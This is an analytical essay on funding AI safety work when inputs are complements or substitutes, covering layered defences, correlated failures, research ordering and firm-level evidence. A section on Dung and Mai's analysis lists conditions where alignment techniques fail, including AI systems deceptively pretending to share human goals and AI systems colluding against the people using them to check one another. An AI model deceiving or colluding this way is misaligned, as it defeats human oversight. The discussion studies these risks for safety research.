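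When success depends on two requirements both holding, correlation doubles its chance from 25% to 50%, but the same correlation doubles the chance that two layers of defence both fail and disaster follows. A funder should therefore want requirements to succeed in the same circumstances and layers to fail in different ones. Krakovna's advice to support research whose assumptions no other group shares applies to layers.

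When the payoffs of different investments add together, a funder who cares only about whether a catastrophe happens can ignore covariance. With layered defences, that funder has to account for it, because covariance affects the expected payoff as well as the variance.

Layers can fail together even if they have no component in common. Suppose half of all threats are easy to stop and half are hard. Prevention and response each fail on 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, so each fails 50% of the time. Of 100 threats, prevention lets through 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones. Response then fails on 41 of those 50, or 82%. The joint failure rate is therefore 41%, compared with 25% if the failures were independent. The formula c × g × e still holds, because g is the chance that response fails given that prevention has failed. But someone who measured g by testing response on a random sample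 of threats would get 50% instead of 82% and underestimate the risk.

### Common-cause failure

One condition can also defeat several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that funders should also work on conditions of this kind, such as bad global governance or regional wars, which do not cause extinction themselves but weaken many defences.

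Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause that makes both fail. Both layers then fail from the shared cause 1% of the time. Each layer also fails for its own reasons about 9% of the time, so both do so together about 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of the time. The joint failure rate is about 1.8%, nearly double the 1% that full independence would give, even though 90% of each layer's failures are independent of the other layer.

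| Investment | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.81% |
| Halve one layer's own failures | 1.41% |
| Halve the shared cause | 1.31% |
| Add a third layer with the same weakness | 1.07% |
| Add eight layers with the same weakness | 1.00% |
| Add a third layer and halve the shared cause | 0.57% |

The third layer is worth buying, but the next seven together remove only 0.07 percentage points of risk. With three layers in place, halving the probability of the shared cause removes 0.5 points. The shared cause keeps the risk at 1% or above, however much is spent on the layers themselves.

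The structure combines both types of interaction. The system is safe only if the shared cause does not strike and at least one layer holds. Both conditions are required, and the layers back each other up in meeting the second.

A funder choosing a new layer should ask how often it fails when the existing ones fail. If the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a new one also fails 10% of the time overall but 60% of the time when the existing one fails, both fail together 6% of the time. A new safeguard that fails 30% of the time, whether or not the existing one does, is less reliable on its own but reduces the joint failure rate to 3%.

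### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend would fail together. At one extreme, if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. At the other, if their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

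To see where actual techniques fall, they take seven techniques and judge whether each would still provide safety under seven adverse conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for instance by accepting a less capable system.
- **Jumps:** AI abilities become extreme or advance suddenly.
- **Deception:** systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
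- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people using them to check one another.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations.

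In the table, a dash means that the technique does not suffer from the condition and a question mark that the answer is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
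| Debate | ? | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

The first three train a model on ratings or labels from people, another AI, or a supervisor less able than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs and trains a stronger AI on the result.

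The first three techniques are the cheapest, but they provide almost no backup for one another. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail under every condition that defeats human feedback. If each condition has an independent 5% chance of arising and always defeats the techniques marked as failing, human feedback fails 23% of the time, and the other two always fail with it. Multiplying the three separate failure rates would wrongly give a 1.6% chance that all three fail together.

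Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate may expose a deceptive system that representation engineering may miss. Representation engineering holds up under the other conditions that defeat debate, except generalisation, which defeats every technique in the table but Scientist AI. With the same invented probabilities, debate fails 23% of the time, representation engineering 10%, and the pair 6%. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on whether the two can work together. They knew of no highly capable general system trained by debate, and adding debate to the usual training process is itself a research problem.

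Scientist AI and iterated amplification fail under the fewest conditions, but both are expensive. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for them and suggest public funding instead. A funder could also work on the cost condition by making companies and governments more willing to pay for safety.

These entries are judgements, some of them shaky, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The table doesn't mark iterated amplification as vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring and testing, which might fail under other conditions. A mark means only a non-negligible chance of failure, and the table doesn't show which conditions are likely and which are remote. It therefore can't give a joint failure rate, but it is a reasonable guide to which pairs deserve a joint experiment.

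### Modest improvements everywhere, or one very good detector?

In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (September 2026), Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi model three detectors, one for a company's network, one for its computers and one for its industrial equipment. An attack succeeds only if all three miss it. They conclude that a company gains more from adding AI to several detectors, so that each catches about 30% of the attacks it would otherwise miss, than from concentrating its AI spending on one.

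Without AI, the three detectors together miss 4.8% of attacks. If AI catches 30% of each detector's misses, the combined miss rate is multiplied by 0.7 three times and falls to 1.6%. To get the same result by improving only one detector, the company would have to catch 66% of that detector's misses. The model doesn't include costs, so it doesn't show which plan is cheaper, and Aljumaily and colleagues did not compare the two plans at equal budgets.

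Suppose one unit of money catches 30% of a detector's misses and the company has 3 units. The comparison depends on what the second and third units do in the same detector:

| What further units do | Missed if one detector gets all 3 units | Missed if each gets 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each catches another 30% of the original misses | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Each catches 30% of the misses that remain | 1.6% | 1.6% |
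| Each catches a smaller share of what remains, as with 1/(1 + x) | 2.1% | 1.6% |

The claim is true only in the last row. Multiplication across layers doesn't favour spreading money across them, since improvements within one layer may multiply too. A company should spread its AI safety spending if it expects the second improvement to a detector to be harder than the first, but the model includes no assumption about how hard detectors are to improve.

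If AI catches 30% of what each detector misses, it raises a company's detection rate by 11.5 percentage points with one detector, 5.4 with two and 3.2 with three, even though the company with three has improved all of them. Measured this way, AI adds least where extra layers have begun to add little, the opposite of what Aljumaily and colleagues write. Only the share of misses removed grows with the number of detectors, from 30% to 51% to 66%.

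Their detectors are synthetic and independent. They note that an attacker who gets past the network detector may be well placed to get past the next one. Improving all three detectors with the same AI model could also give them the same blind spots, making them more likely to fail together.

Their result on human review is more useful. Each detector raises an alarm on 5% of harmless events, and three detectors together do so on 14.3%. An analyst who reviews every alarm removes most of the false ones but also dismisses a tenth of the real attacks, so the detection rate drops from 98.4% to 88.5%. That drop depends on the assumption that the automatic response to an unreviewed alarm always works. The detectors are layers because any one of them can raise the alarm, while the analyst is a requirement because an alarm leads to action only if the analyst agrees. The analyst would be a layer if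 they reviewed events that no detector had flagged. Before funding human oversight as an extra layer, a funder should find out whether the reviewer can only stop an intervention or can also start one.

### Survival and flourishing

In the literature on long-term priorities, the clearest case of requirements that must all hold is in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by William MacAskill and Phil Trammell. The paper approximates the value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

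The illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. An extra percentage point of F adds 0.8 points of value, eight times the 0.1 points that an extra point of S adds. Forethought prefers to compare shrinking each shortfall by the same proportion. Cutting the 90% shortfall in F by a hundredth of its size adds 36 times as much value as doing the same to the 20% shortfall in S. Across the figures Forethought considers reasonable, this ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801.

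Survival (S) and flourishing (F) are strong complements. Raising S alone to 100% would add 2 points of value, raising F alone to 100% would add 72, and raising both would add 92. A point of F is worth eight times as much as a point of S, but survival is still the better buy if a unit of money raises S by more than eight times as many points as it raises F. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, and that these roughly cancel out. Neither guess rests on data, and a tenfold error in either would outweigh the factor of 8.

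Forethought concludes that the model supports a diversified portfolio, but the multiplicative form alone doesn't establish this. Some of each input already exists, so spending on either one alone has some return, and a small funder should put everything into whichever is currently better value. The field as a whole should spread its money if returns on each input diminish, as they probably do.

The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on the correlation between S and F. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk averages 20%. But 95% of the risk is in the badly run world, so preventing a catastrophe saves a future with an expected F of only 1.9%, which is worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest.

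This assumes that survival work prevents the same fraction of catastrophes in both worlds. If it lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in each, the futures it saves have an F of 10%, and the discount disappears.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) introduced the series on an online forum, where a reader, Larks, objected that the correlation could have the opposite sign. Competition between companies and countries increases AI risk, but it has also driven much of human progress, so a world under a single power might be safer but worse. The table uses Forethought's numbers for all three possibilities.

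| Relation between safety and quality | Value of the future | F in the futures that survival work saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 10% |
| Safer worlds are better | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| Safer worlds are worse | 6.4% | 18.1% |

When the two requirements tend to hold together, the future is worth more in expectation, but survival work is worth less because survival is most at risk in worlds whose futures would be worth least. If Larks is right, the averages understate the value of survival work by nearly half.

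MacAskill replied that the historical success of competition is an unclear guide to a world with advanced AI. He added that if the future's value comes from many things multiplied together, it is better for them to go well or badly together, and that a single decision-maker would make this happen. He is torn about this conclusion and starts from a preference for decentralisation.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates the size of the effect with a toy model in which value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 50%, but the average value is only about 3%. If the five factors were perfectly correlated, the average value would be one sixth, or about 17%, with no improvement in any single factor.

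In the same model, returns rise steeply as more requirements are met. Perfecting one of the five factors raises the average from 3.1% to 6.3%. Once four are perfect, perfecting the fifth raises it from 50% to 100%, a gain sixteen times as large in percentage points.

None of these models allows for a future worse than nothing. JackM, another reader of MacAskill's post, pointed out that survival is good only if the future it makes possible is good. In the formula, the return on S is F, so a negative F would make survival work harmful. Forethought assumes that F is positive. MacAskill agreed and gave this as one reason to work on flourishing, but accepted that any particular attempt to improve the future might also backfire.

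## In what order to fund inputs that may turn out to be unobtainable

The scarcest-input rule assumes that money can buy more of whatever is missing, but research sometimes fails. Suppose a safety plan needs a detector that recognises deception from an AI system's internal activity, and software that shuts the system down when the detector raises an alarm. Each costs 1 unit of money to develop. The detector has a 20% chance of working and the software a 90% chance, and the funder finds out whether each one works only after paying for it. The prize, meaning the payoff before costs, is 20 if both work and nothing otherwise.

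The chance that both work is 18%, so the plan brings in 3.6 on average whatever the order. The cost depends on the order, because the funder can stop after a failure. Starting with the detector costs 1, plus another 1 in the 20% of cases where the detector works, for an average of 1.2. Starting with the software costs 1.9 on average.

| Plan | Expected cost | Net payoff, prize of 20 | Net payoff, prize of 10 |
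|---|---|---|---|
| Detector first | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Software first | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Both at once | 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

With a prize of 10, the plan is worth starting only if the detector comes first. A funder who began with the software and saw it work should still fund the detector, which costs 1 and now brings in 2 on average. But the software's success is weak evidence that the whole plan will work, because it raises the chance only from 18% to 20%, while success with the detector would have raised it to 90%.

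### The ordering rule

Let the two components cost c1 and c2 and work with probabilities p1 and p2. Starting with component 1 costs c1 + p1c2 on average, and starting with component 2 costs c2 + p2c1. Component 1 should go first if

c1/(1 − p1) < c2/(1 − p2).

The funder should therefore start with the component that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure. This ratio is 1.25 for the detector and 10 for the software. The rule also works for longer lists. Swapping two neighbouring components changes neither the cost of the earlier ones nor the chance of reaching the later ones, so the funder can keep swapping neighbours until the ratios rise from first to last. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit the result to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who found it independently.

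This rule doesn't always put the hardest part first. If the detector cost 10, its ratio would be 12.5 and the software should go first, at an expected cost of 10 instead of 10.2. The prize doesn't appear in the ratio, so it affects whether to start but not which input to fund first.

Cheap tests that can stop a project early are valuable for the same reason. Suppose a pilot costs 0.1, passes every detector that would work, and rejects half of those that would not. The funder pays for the full detector only 60% of the time, and the expected cost of the plan falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

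Planners can easily miss this. De Reyck and Leus (2008), in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*, observe that project planning had typically ignored the risk of technical failure and scheduled only for success. When the project succeeds, every order costs 2, so the order seems not to matter.

The rule also requires the components to succeed or fail independently. Suppose three components cost 1 each. A and B each have a 50% chance and always succeed or fail together, while C has an independent 60% chance. The rule gives the order A, B, C, which costs 2 on average. The order A, C, B costs only 1.8, because once A has worked, B is certain to work, so funding it next can't give the funder a reason to stop. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that with dependent outcomes the problem becomes computationally hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always finds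 the best order for a long list. A funder with three or four components can compare every order.

### When to pay for everything at once

Funding the detector and the software together costs 0.8 more on average than the best sequence, because 80% of the time the software turns out to be useless, but the plan is ready sooner. If waiting for the second stage cuts the prize to a fraction d of its value, the best sequence is worth 3.6d − 1.2, while funding both at once is worth 1.6. Funding both at once is better when d is below about 0.78.

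In general, paying for component 2 early wastes (1 − p1) × c2 on average and saves (1 − d) × p1 × p2 × prize. With a prize of 100 instead of 20, funding both together would be justified if delay reduced the prize by 4.4%. If the detector had a 90% chance of working and the prize were 20, a 0.6% reduction would be enough. Parallel funding therefore suits large prizes and components that will probably work. Many safety plans have a large prize relative to their cost, so a funder who thinks the components are likely to succeed has good reason to start them together. The case is weaker when the first component is unlikely to work and the second is expensive.

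With a deadline, delay can eliminate the whole payoff. If each component takes a year and a company will release the AI system in a year, funding the components one after the other yields nothing, so the funder has to pay for both now. When the release date is uncertain, d can stand for the chance that the plan will still be in time after the extra stage. With a prize of 20, the funder should start both if there is more than a 22% chance that the sequence would finish too late.

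Agnetis and colleagues study teams that can run several tests at the same time and must finish all of them by a fixed date. In their model the prize doesn't shrink before that date, so teams run tests together only because there are fewer periods than tests. The ordering rule then ranks whole batches by their cost divided by the chance that at least one test in the batch fails. But choosing the best-looking batch one period at a time can produce a very bad schedule.

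One of their examples has three components and two periods, with room for two tests in each period. The first component costs 1 to test and has a small chance of working, say 1%. The second is free to test and the third costs 100, and each of these works 99% of the time. The free test has the lowest ratio, so a funder following the rule step by step runs it first and then tests the other two together in the second period, at an expected cost of about 100. Testing the doubtful component first, and the other two only if it works, has an expected cost of 2.

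It makes sense to stagger some purchases even when every input is sure to work. *Learning, Complementarities, and Asynchronous Use of Technology* considers complementary inputs when one of them needs a learning period before anyone can use it effectively. It is generally better to buy such inputs at different dates, because the others would sit partly idle until the learning is over. The paper offers evidence from car making, television broadcasting, electricity supply and railways. If evaluators need two years of training, funders should probably pay for the training first and buy the evaluators' computing power later.

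### When separate organisations choose the order

A single funder can impose the best order, but organisations that each control one component may not follow it. Biagi and Denicolò (2014), in *Timing of Discovery and the Division of Profit With Complementary Innovations*, show that it is sometimes best to research complementary innovations one at a time in a set order, even if each could be achieved without the others. When specialised firms do the research, each has an incentive to delay investing until the others have succeeded. They conclude that policy should speed up research by rewarding early innovators more generously than late ones.

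Suppose, for example, that separate teams would build the detector and the software, each paying its own costs, and would split the prize of 20 equally if both succeed. Each team would rather wait for the other to go first. The detector team expects a net payoff of 0.8 if it goes first and 0.9 if it waits for the software, and the software team expects 0.8 if it goes first and 1.6 if it waits for the detector.

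Now suppose whoever finishes first gets 11 and the other gets 9. The detector team expects 0.98 from going first and 0.72 from waiting, so it starts. The software team expects 0.98 from going first and 1.42 from waiting, so it still prefers to wait, and the teams go in the right order. Any first reward between about 10.3 and 12.2 produces this order. Above that range, the software team also wants to go first.

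Firms that can work on either component have a different problem. *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* (Choi and Gerlach, 2011) models two firms that each choose one of two components to work on in each of two periods. The first firm to complete a component patents it, and if each firm ends up with one patent, they split the product's value equally. In the paper's example, an attempt at the easy component always succeeds and an attempt at the hard one succeeds half the time. Both components are ready by the end with probability 7/8 if the firms start on different ones, and 3/4 if both start on the easy one. Both firms still start on the easy one, because each then expects 12/32 of the product's value, while a firm that switched to the hard one would expect only 11/32. The easy component is attractive because its patent entitles the holder to half the value if the other firm completes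 the hard one.

If the chances are 90% and 20%, as for the software and the detector, both firms again start on the easy component, and the chance of finishing falls from 47% to 36%. The bias is strongest when one component is easy and the other moderately hard. If both are very hard, the firms divide the work properly. Choi and Gerlach find that the bias disappears in the two-firm model under prior user rights, which let every firm that made a discovery use it.

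Adding firms doesn't solve the problem. When each firm has only one attempt, half of them choose each component, however difficult each one is. Ten teams facing the same chances would split five and five and would complete both components 67% of the time. A planner would put eight on the detector and two on the software, which would raise the chance of completing both to 82%.

The two papers predict opposite mistakes because their firms have different incentives. Research is free in Choi and Gerlach's model, so a firm saves nothing by waiting and may rush to get the easy patent before a rival does. (Free research also makes the order irrelevant to a firm working alone.) Biagi and Denicolò's firms are specialised and have to invest, so a firm may wait to avoid spending money on a project that another firm's failure would ruin. Safety organisations rarely compete for patents, but they do compete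 for credit and grants, and an easy component brings both sooner. I expect rushing where many groups could do the work, and waiting where only one could.

### Rival approaches to one component

The ordering rule reverses when the funder needs only one of several options to work, as with layers of defence. It is then best to start with the option that has the lowest cost divided by its chance of success. If either the detector or the software were enough by itself, starting with the software would cost 1.1 on average and starting with the detector 1.8.

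Real projects mix the two cases. *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource* (Coolen, Wei and colleagues) models research projects made up of modules. A failed module can make the whole project fail, but a module succeeds if any one of its activities does. To order the activities in such a project, the funder can find the best sequence within each module, work out the module's expected cost and chance of success, and then treat the module as a single component.

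Suppose there is a second, independent way to build the detector, which also costs 1 and has a 20% chance of working. Trying it if the first fails raises the plan's net payoff from 2.4 to 4.3. Adding a second way to build the software instead, just as good as the first, would raise the net payoff by only 0.3.

The less a funder knows about which of two rival approaches will work, the stronger the case for trying both at once. *Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich 2015) models a researcher with two projects, exactly one of which can produce successes, who doesn't know which one it is. Suppose the right project produces an average of one success a year, each worth 1, and the researcher discounts the future at 10% a year. If each project costs 0.4 a year to run, the researcher should run both when the chance that the first is the right one is between 29% and 71%, and otherwise run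 only the likelier one. If each costs 0.8 a year, the range for running both shrinks to 46–54%.

Someone who starts with 80% confidence in the first project and sees no success will fall to 71% after about six months. Francetich's researcher then adds the second project and keeps the first, because its lack of success may be bad luck. The advice changes if research is expensive and the researcher is impatient. With a cost of 0.8 and a discount rate of 50%, running both projects is never worthwhile, and a researcher who is between 43% and 57% confident should run neither.

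Francetich's researcher knows that one of the projects will work. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, instead considers a solver who can keep paying for new approaches to a problem. The problem may be easy or hard, and any approach may be flawed. If the solver knows the difficulty, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, then drop it for good. If not, the solver should alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones.

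In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the time units are years, a valid approach takes six months on average to solve an easy problem and a year to solve a hard one. The solver works on the first approach for about 13 months without success, which lowers the chance that it is valid to 41%. After another 13 months without success on the second approach, the chance that the first is valid rises to 43%. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first failure becomes weaker evidence against the first approach. The second failure also makes a third approach look less promising, so the solver returns to the first two for a while before paying for a third.

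How long the solver should persist depends on what "hard" means. If hard problems just take longer to solve, Wu's solver never stops generating approaches. After enough failures, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed. Flawed approaches give no evidence about the problem's difficulty, so a new one looks worth trying again. If hard problems are impossible, the solver stops after a finite number of approaches. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) also finds that search can continue indefinitely, but for a different reason, which is that a failure on one project raises the chance that an untried one will work. In standard models with a single uncertain project, the searcher gives up after enough failures.

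Wu also adds an investor, who pays an entrepreneur with a share of the value of success. The entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries fewer new ones than the investor would like. Wu finds that the investor should offer a larger share for early success, since new approaches tried early keep raising the chance of a breakthrough later. But as failures make both sides more pessimistic, the investor becomes willing to give up more to keep the search going. These two effects oppose each other, and the best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure.

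## What observational studies show

Every split calculated so far assumes a value for the interaction. Economists have tried to measure interactions since the late 1980s, mostly between ways of managing staff inside firms. They rely on two tests, which *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices* (Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos, 2007) compares.

The adoption test checks whether firms that use one practice are more likely to use another, after allowing for size, industry and anything else the analyst can observe. If bonuses and teamwork make each other more profitable, they should tend to appear together. The performance test compares firms that have both practices, one of them or neither. The estimated interaction is

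both + neither − bonuses only − teams only,

where each term is the average performance of that group. The same sum gave 8 for the testing programme and the rule.

The adoption test works only if managers know which practices fit together and choose accordingly, while the performance test requires some of them to choose badly. If every country in the testing example had made the best choice, all of them would have both measures, and nobody could observe what testing achieves alone.

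### Differences that the analyst cannot see

Both tests can mislead when firms differ in ways the data do not record. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, model firms that choose their own practices and whose costs and returns vary in ways the analyst does not see. The direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements, and on whether firms that gain a lot from one practice also tend to gain a lot from the other.

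Suppose bonuses and teams do not interact. Excellent managers run 40% of firms, and these firms gain 4 from each practice after costs. Poor managers run another 40%, and these firms would lose 1 on each. Of the remaining firms, half gain 2 from bonuses and would lose 1 on teams, and the other half gain 2 from teams and would lose 1 on bonuses. Every firm adopts only the practices it gains from.

| Practices adopted | Share of firms | Payoff |
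|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0 |
| Bonuses only | 10% | 2 |
| Teams only | 10% | 2 |
| Both | 40% | 8 |

Suppose half of all firms use bonuses and half use teams. If the two choices were unrelated, 25% of firms would use both, but 40% do. Suppose also that performance averages 8 in firms with both practices, 0 in firms with neither, and 2 in firms with only one. The performance test compares the sum for both and neither with the sum for each practice alone, which gives 8 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 4. Both results suggest that bonuses and teams are complements, but in this example good management causes both results.

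The performance test can also make complements look like substitutes. Suppose two practices are complements with an interaction of 3, and that each practice alone would bring a firm 6, −2 or −4, with equal chances and independently of the other practice. A firm with 6 and 6 adopts both and gets 15. A firm with 6 and −2 also adopts both, because the interaction exceeds the loss of 2, and gets 7. A firm with 6 and −4 adopts only the good practice and gets 6, and a firm with no 6 adopts neither and gets 0. Firms with both practices average 9.7, so the test gives 9.7 + 0 − 6 − 6 = −2.3, which the analyst reads as substitution. The complementarity itself causes this error, because it leads some firms to adopt a practice that would hurt them on its own, and these firms lower the average for firms with both.

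Here the adoption test would have given the right answer, since a third of firms use both practices and only a fifth would do so by chance. But the tests can be wrong even when they agree. Athey and Stern find conditions under which several procedures are all biased in the same direction, as in the example with the good managers.

Athey and Stern's remedy requires information on something that changes the cost or return of one practice and is unrelated to the unseen differences between firms. Suppose a government pays every firm 5 to introduce bonuses. In the example with an interaction of 3, all firms then have bonuses, and the share with teams rises from 44% to 67%, although the subsidy doesn't cover teams. In the example with no interaction, the same subsidy leaves the share with teams at 50%. This uses Topkis's theorem as a test. If raising the return on one input raises the use of another,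 they are complements. Athey and Stern estimate the performance and adoption equations together, which also provides a check, because if firms choose well, the same payoff should explain both what they adopt and how they perform.

A funder comparing AI companies would face the same problem. Companies with strong evaluation teams may also have strong security teams and fewer accidents, but a chief executive who cares about safety would produce all three even if neither team made the other more effective.

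### Steel, software and taxes

Researchers can limit unseen differences between firms by studying ones that do nearly the same thing. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) studied 36 similar steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) describe the data, which include up to 2,190 monthly observations, or a little over five years per line on average. The researchers visited the sites and interviewed the managers about pay, jobs and machinery.

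Steel production lines that combined incentive pay, teams, flexible job assignments, employment security and training were substantially more productive than lines with narrow jobs, strict work rules and hourly pay under close supervision. A summary of this research in the NBER Reporter (2009) puts the gain in integrated steel mills at 10%. The working paper, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995), reports that practices adopted in isolation had no effect on productivity. If each practice alone adds nothing and the full set adds 10%, interactions among the practices account for the whole gain.

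The lines still chose their own practices, and those that adopted a practice may have been the ones that gained most from it. Ichniowski and Shaw (2009) discuss this problem in *Insider Econometrics*. Suppose half of all plants would gain 10% from a practice and half would gain 2%, and only the first half adopt it. The adopters improve by 10%, a randomised experiment would find an average gain of 6%, and persuading the remaining plants to adopt would bring a gain of 2%. Ichniowski and Shaw argue that 10% is the relevant figure for a manager whose plant resembles the adopters. But a safety funder often pays organisations to do things they have not chosen to do, and for that purpose the relevant figure is 2%.

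*Using "Insider Econometrics" to Study Productivity*, by Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, reports that the same research group visited 34 steel minimill lines at 19 companies. *Opportunity Counts*, by Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, finds that group bonuses raise productivity and that adding teams raises it further. Together, the two practices add over 3,000 tons of steel a year, worth more than $1.4 million. Correcting for selective adoption changed the estimates little. Teams helped more on complex lines, which were also more likely to have them, so companies did tend to adopt teams where the gains were larger. The further gain from teams does not prove an interaction, because the gains from two unrelated practices would also add up.

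*Three-Way Complementarities*, by Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, examines three practices: software for managing staff, performance pay, and analytics that monitor employees' work and give them feedback. It combines a survey of 189 firms with 11 years of records on software adoption. Ninety of the firms adopted the software, according to a course summary from Temple University. Adoption was highest in firms that already had both of the other practices. NYU Stern reports that using all three together raised productivity by as much as 16%.

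Prosperous firms may buy more software. Aral and colleagues address this by using the gap between buying a system and switching it on, which can last years. Productivity rose when the system went live, not when the firm bought it, so prosperity is unlikely to explain the purchase. However, a capable new manager who gets a stalled system running may improve other things in the same month, and those changes could also explain the rise.

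The Canadian study comes closest to Athey and Stern's remedy. Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, use a nationally representative sample of firms and regional differences in how steeply income tax rises with earnings. A steeper tax takes more of a large bonus, which makes performance pay less attractive for reasons unrelated to how well a firm is run. They find that performance pay and delegated decision-making are complements. Firms delegated decisions mostly to managers rather than to the workforce in general.

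This design works only if the tax affects delegation solely through pay. If steep taxes also drive away the skilled people to whom firms would delegate, taxes and delegation would be linked even if pay and delegation did not interact. The estimate also applies only to firms whose pay responds to taxes. Even so, it is better evidence than a comparison of firms that chose their pay freely, because the quality of a firm's management does not affect the tax rate.

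### Pairs of practices and whole systems

Ennen and Richter (2009) reviewed this literature in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*. They searched 80 leading journals from 1988 to 2008 and selected 73 empirical studies, none of them an experiment. Almost all compared firms at one time or over a short period.

The results in Ennen and Richter's review depend heavily on the method. Of 44 studies that tested interactions between a few named practices or resources, 19 found complements throughout, 5 found none, and 20 had mixed results. Of 29 studies that compared whole systems of practices, 24 found complements throughout (another passage of the review gives 23). Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity is a property of whole systems and that a test of two or three elements can miss it. The steel result, where single practices had no effect, fits this conclusion.

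A study that scores how closely a firm matches a complete set of practices may not estimate what each practice does alone, so separate benefits can look like complementarity. Suppose five practices each add 2% and never interact. Firms with all five would still outperform firms with none by 10%. The steel study guards against this by also examining single practices, but a funder who reads only that "the package works" can't tell whether a fifth of the package would bring a fifth of the benefit or none.

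Complementarity was more common between unlike things, such as a firm's skills and its strategy, than between similar ones. The system studies with mixed results all concerned relationships between firms, such as alliances, so complements may be less dependable when a funder places them in separate organisations.

Testing practices two at a time can also mislead when there are three or more, because two practices may be complements only if a third is in place, as with the clothing chain's deliveries. Suppose the testing programme and the rule have an interaction of 4 in countries with a skilled regulator and −2 in the rest, where the rule only makes companies less candid with testers. If half the countries have a skilled regulator, a study that leaves out the regulator finds an average interaction of about 1. A reader would conclude that every country should combine the two, but the countries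 without a skilled regulator would be worse off for doing so.

Lokshin and colleagues therefore require the interaction between two practices to have the same sign in every combination of the other practices. That gives two conditions per pair with three practices, four with four, and 256 with ten. They fit the data three times, assuming that the two practices are complements in every combination, that they are substitutes in every combination, and that they do not interact. They then take the better fit of the first two and test whether it is significantly better than the fit with no interaction.

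They simulated 10,000 cases with 1,000 firms and three practices each, and counted how often each method correctly identified the relationship between two of the practices:

| Share of performance that the model explains | Every combination | All pairs in one model | One pair at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 79% | 74% |
| 50% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| 10% | 63% | 66% | 64% |

In about a quarter of the cases, the two practices were complements in one setting and substitutes in the other. Where the model explained 90% of performance, testing all the pairs together wrongly gave a single verdict in 84% of these cases, compared with 21% for the full test. Where the model explained only 10%, the full test missed 40% of the true complements, and no method did well. Real studies should do worse, because the simulated firms have no hidden differences like those in Athey and Stern's model. Safety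 spending probably explains a small part of any measurable outcome, so a study that finds no interaction between two kinds of safety work would be weak evidence that none exists.

### Researchers and computing power at AI companies

The studies of firms show that interactions exist, but their sizes don't carry over to AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the most direct estimate for AI research. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, because whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more computing power depends on that elasticity.

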